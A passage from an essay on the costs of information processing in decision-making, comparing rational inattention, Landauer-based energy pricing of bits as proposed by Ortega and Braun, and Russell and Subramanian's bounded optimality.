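where the menu is the assignment of coverage to plans, the state is the consumer's health, and A is the recommended plan. When she knows neither, each term contains one bit, and the total is the price of one bit. When she already knows her health, the second term is zero, and the total is η times that price. With η = 0.4, learning which plan is which therefore has 40% of the cost of learning which plan she needs when both are unknown. Standard rational inattention gives the same cost in both cases.

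All these proposals require more information about the agent than β alone. Ortega's requires the shape of f, the Wasserstein distance requires the distance between each pair of actions, and Engh's requires the relative difficulty of two kinds of learning. The distances between actions might come from the task or from the agent's body, and telling which requires knowledge of the agent.

### Energy

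Physics might supply a price that applies to every device. Ortega and Braun start with a single gas molecule in a box. Pushing the molecule into a fraction p of the box, at a constant temperature T, takes work equal to

kT ln(1/p)

where k is Boltzmann's constant. Fixing which half of the box contains the molecule takes kT ln 2, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Ortega and Braun take this to be the energy equivalent of one bit. They appeal to Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, which states that erasing a bit releases at least that much heat.

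The memory that links an agent's state to its action holds at least as many bits as the policy complexity. By Landauer's principle, a device that wipes this memory after each decision must therefore release at least kT ln 2 of heat per bit of policy complexity, whatever it is made of.

But Landauer's minimum is far below the energy agents use. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and at Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits per second, that is 2 joules per bit, nearly 10²¹ times the minimum. Most of that energy would be spent even if the person were resting, so 2 joules is a poor estimate of the energy needed to process one more bit. Landauer's minimum is too far below actual energy use to help determine whether a brain should use two bits or three.

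Landauer's principle also concerns erasure, not computation in general. A computer that can run its steps backwards doesn't have to erase its intermediate results, but one that can't must release heat to erase them all. If a machine searched for the 512-bit string and erased a single bit per attempt, a full search would release about 10¹³³ joules. Nearly all of that heat would come from failed attempts, while policy complexity includes only the one bit in the answer.

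Applying the formula to devices other than a molecule requires an additional assumption. Ortega and Braun consider a coin, a door and a train, each with two positions, and suppose that they behave like the molecule except that each bit takes more energy, increasing from the coin to the train. This can't be right for a train. Suppose it faces north with probability p, and a crew wants it to face north. The crew turns it only when it faces south, so the average work is 1 − p turns. When p is one half, the logarithm gives one bit and the average work is half a turn, so each bit should take half a turn. If p is 1%, the logarithm gives 6.6 bits, and the formula predicts 3.3 turns, although the crew never needs more than one. The energy needed to set a train's position isn't proportional to the logarithm, so using a larger constant doesn't correct the formula.

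The constant also allows the cost of a bit to differ between devices. Ortega and Braun leave for later work the question of how these thermodynamic costs relate to the time and memory that algorithms need.

### Naming the machine

In Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality, the theorist specifies a computer, a set of environments and a way of scoring behaviour, then looks for the program that gets the highest average score on that computer. If the world changes while the program runs, the score already reflects the delay, so the theorist doesn't need a separate penalty for computation.

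This definition gives sensible answers where the count of bits doesn't. If the machines have an hour to open the lock that displays the scrambled password, the best program for the fast machine runs a full search. The best program for the slow machine runs a search with a tiny chance of success, or does something more useful with the hour if it can. When the password is in plain view, the best program on both machines copies it. For the 512-bit string, the best program guesses.

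Bounded optimality ranks programs by their average performance. For any particular scrambled string, there is a short program that prints the right answer because the answer is written into it, but over random strings that program does no better than guessing. Policy complexity is an average too, taken over states, so neither approach can be used to judge a single action by itself.

A theory that specifies the machine can be applied only if somebody knows what the machine is. Nobody can list the programs that a mouse's brain can run, but Gershman and Lak could calculate how much water a mouse could have earned at its policy complexity and compare that with what it did earn. Even when the machine is known, finding the best program means searching a vast set with no general shortcut. According to Ortega and colleagues, practical versions often have the agent reason about its own reasoning.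 Russell and Subramanian's definition avoids the regress of reasoning about reasoning because the designer does the searching, but it gives no formula like the exponential policy and no general prediction about which mistakes an agent will make.

The information account provides both of these, along with a limit that applies even to machines nobody has built. For example, the trade-off curve can show that no controller with a 10-bit link to its sensors could land a drone safely, before anyone writes any code. If the curve allows a safe landing, the designer still has to analyze the drone's processor and its programs to find out whether it can compute the commands in time.

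Gottwald and Braun combine the two by listing the policies that the machine can produce and maximising the free energy over that list only. For the 512-bit string, the list would contain only policies that guess, and the best of them uses zero bits. If the list is complete and accounts for the machine's running time for every policy, it already covers the limits on computation, and the information penalty has to represent something else, such as a narrow link between sensor and processor. They also note that their lists describe only how outputs depend on inputs, which is far less detail than a list of programs would give. Two programs with the same outputs for every input count as one policy, even if one takes a second and the other a century.
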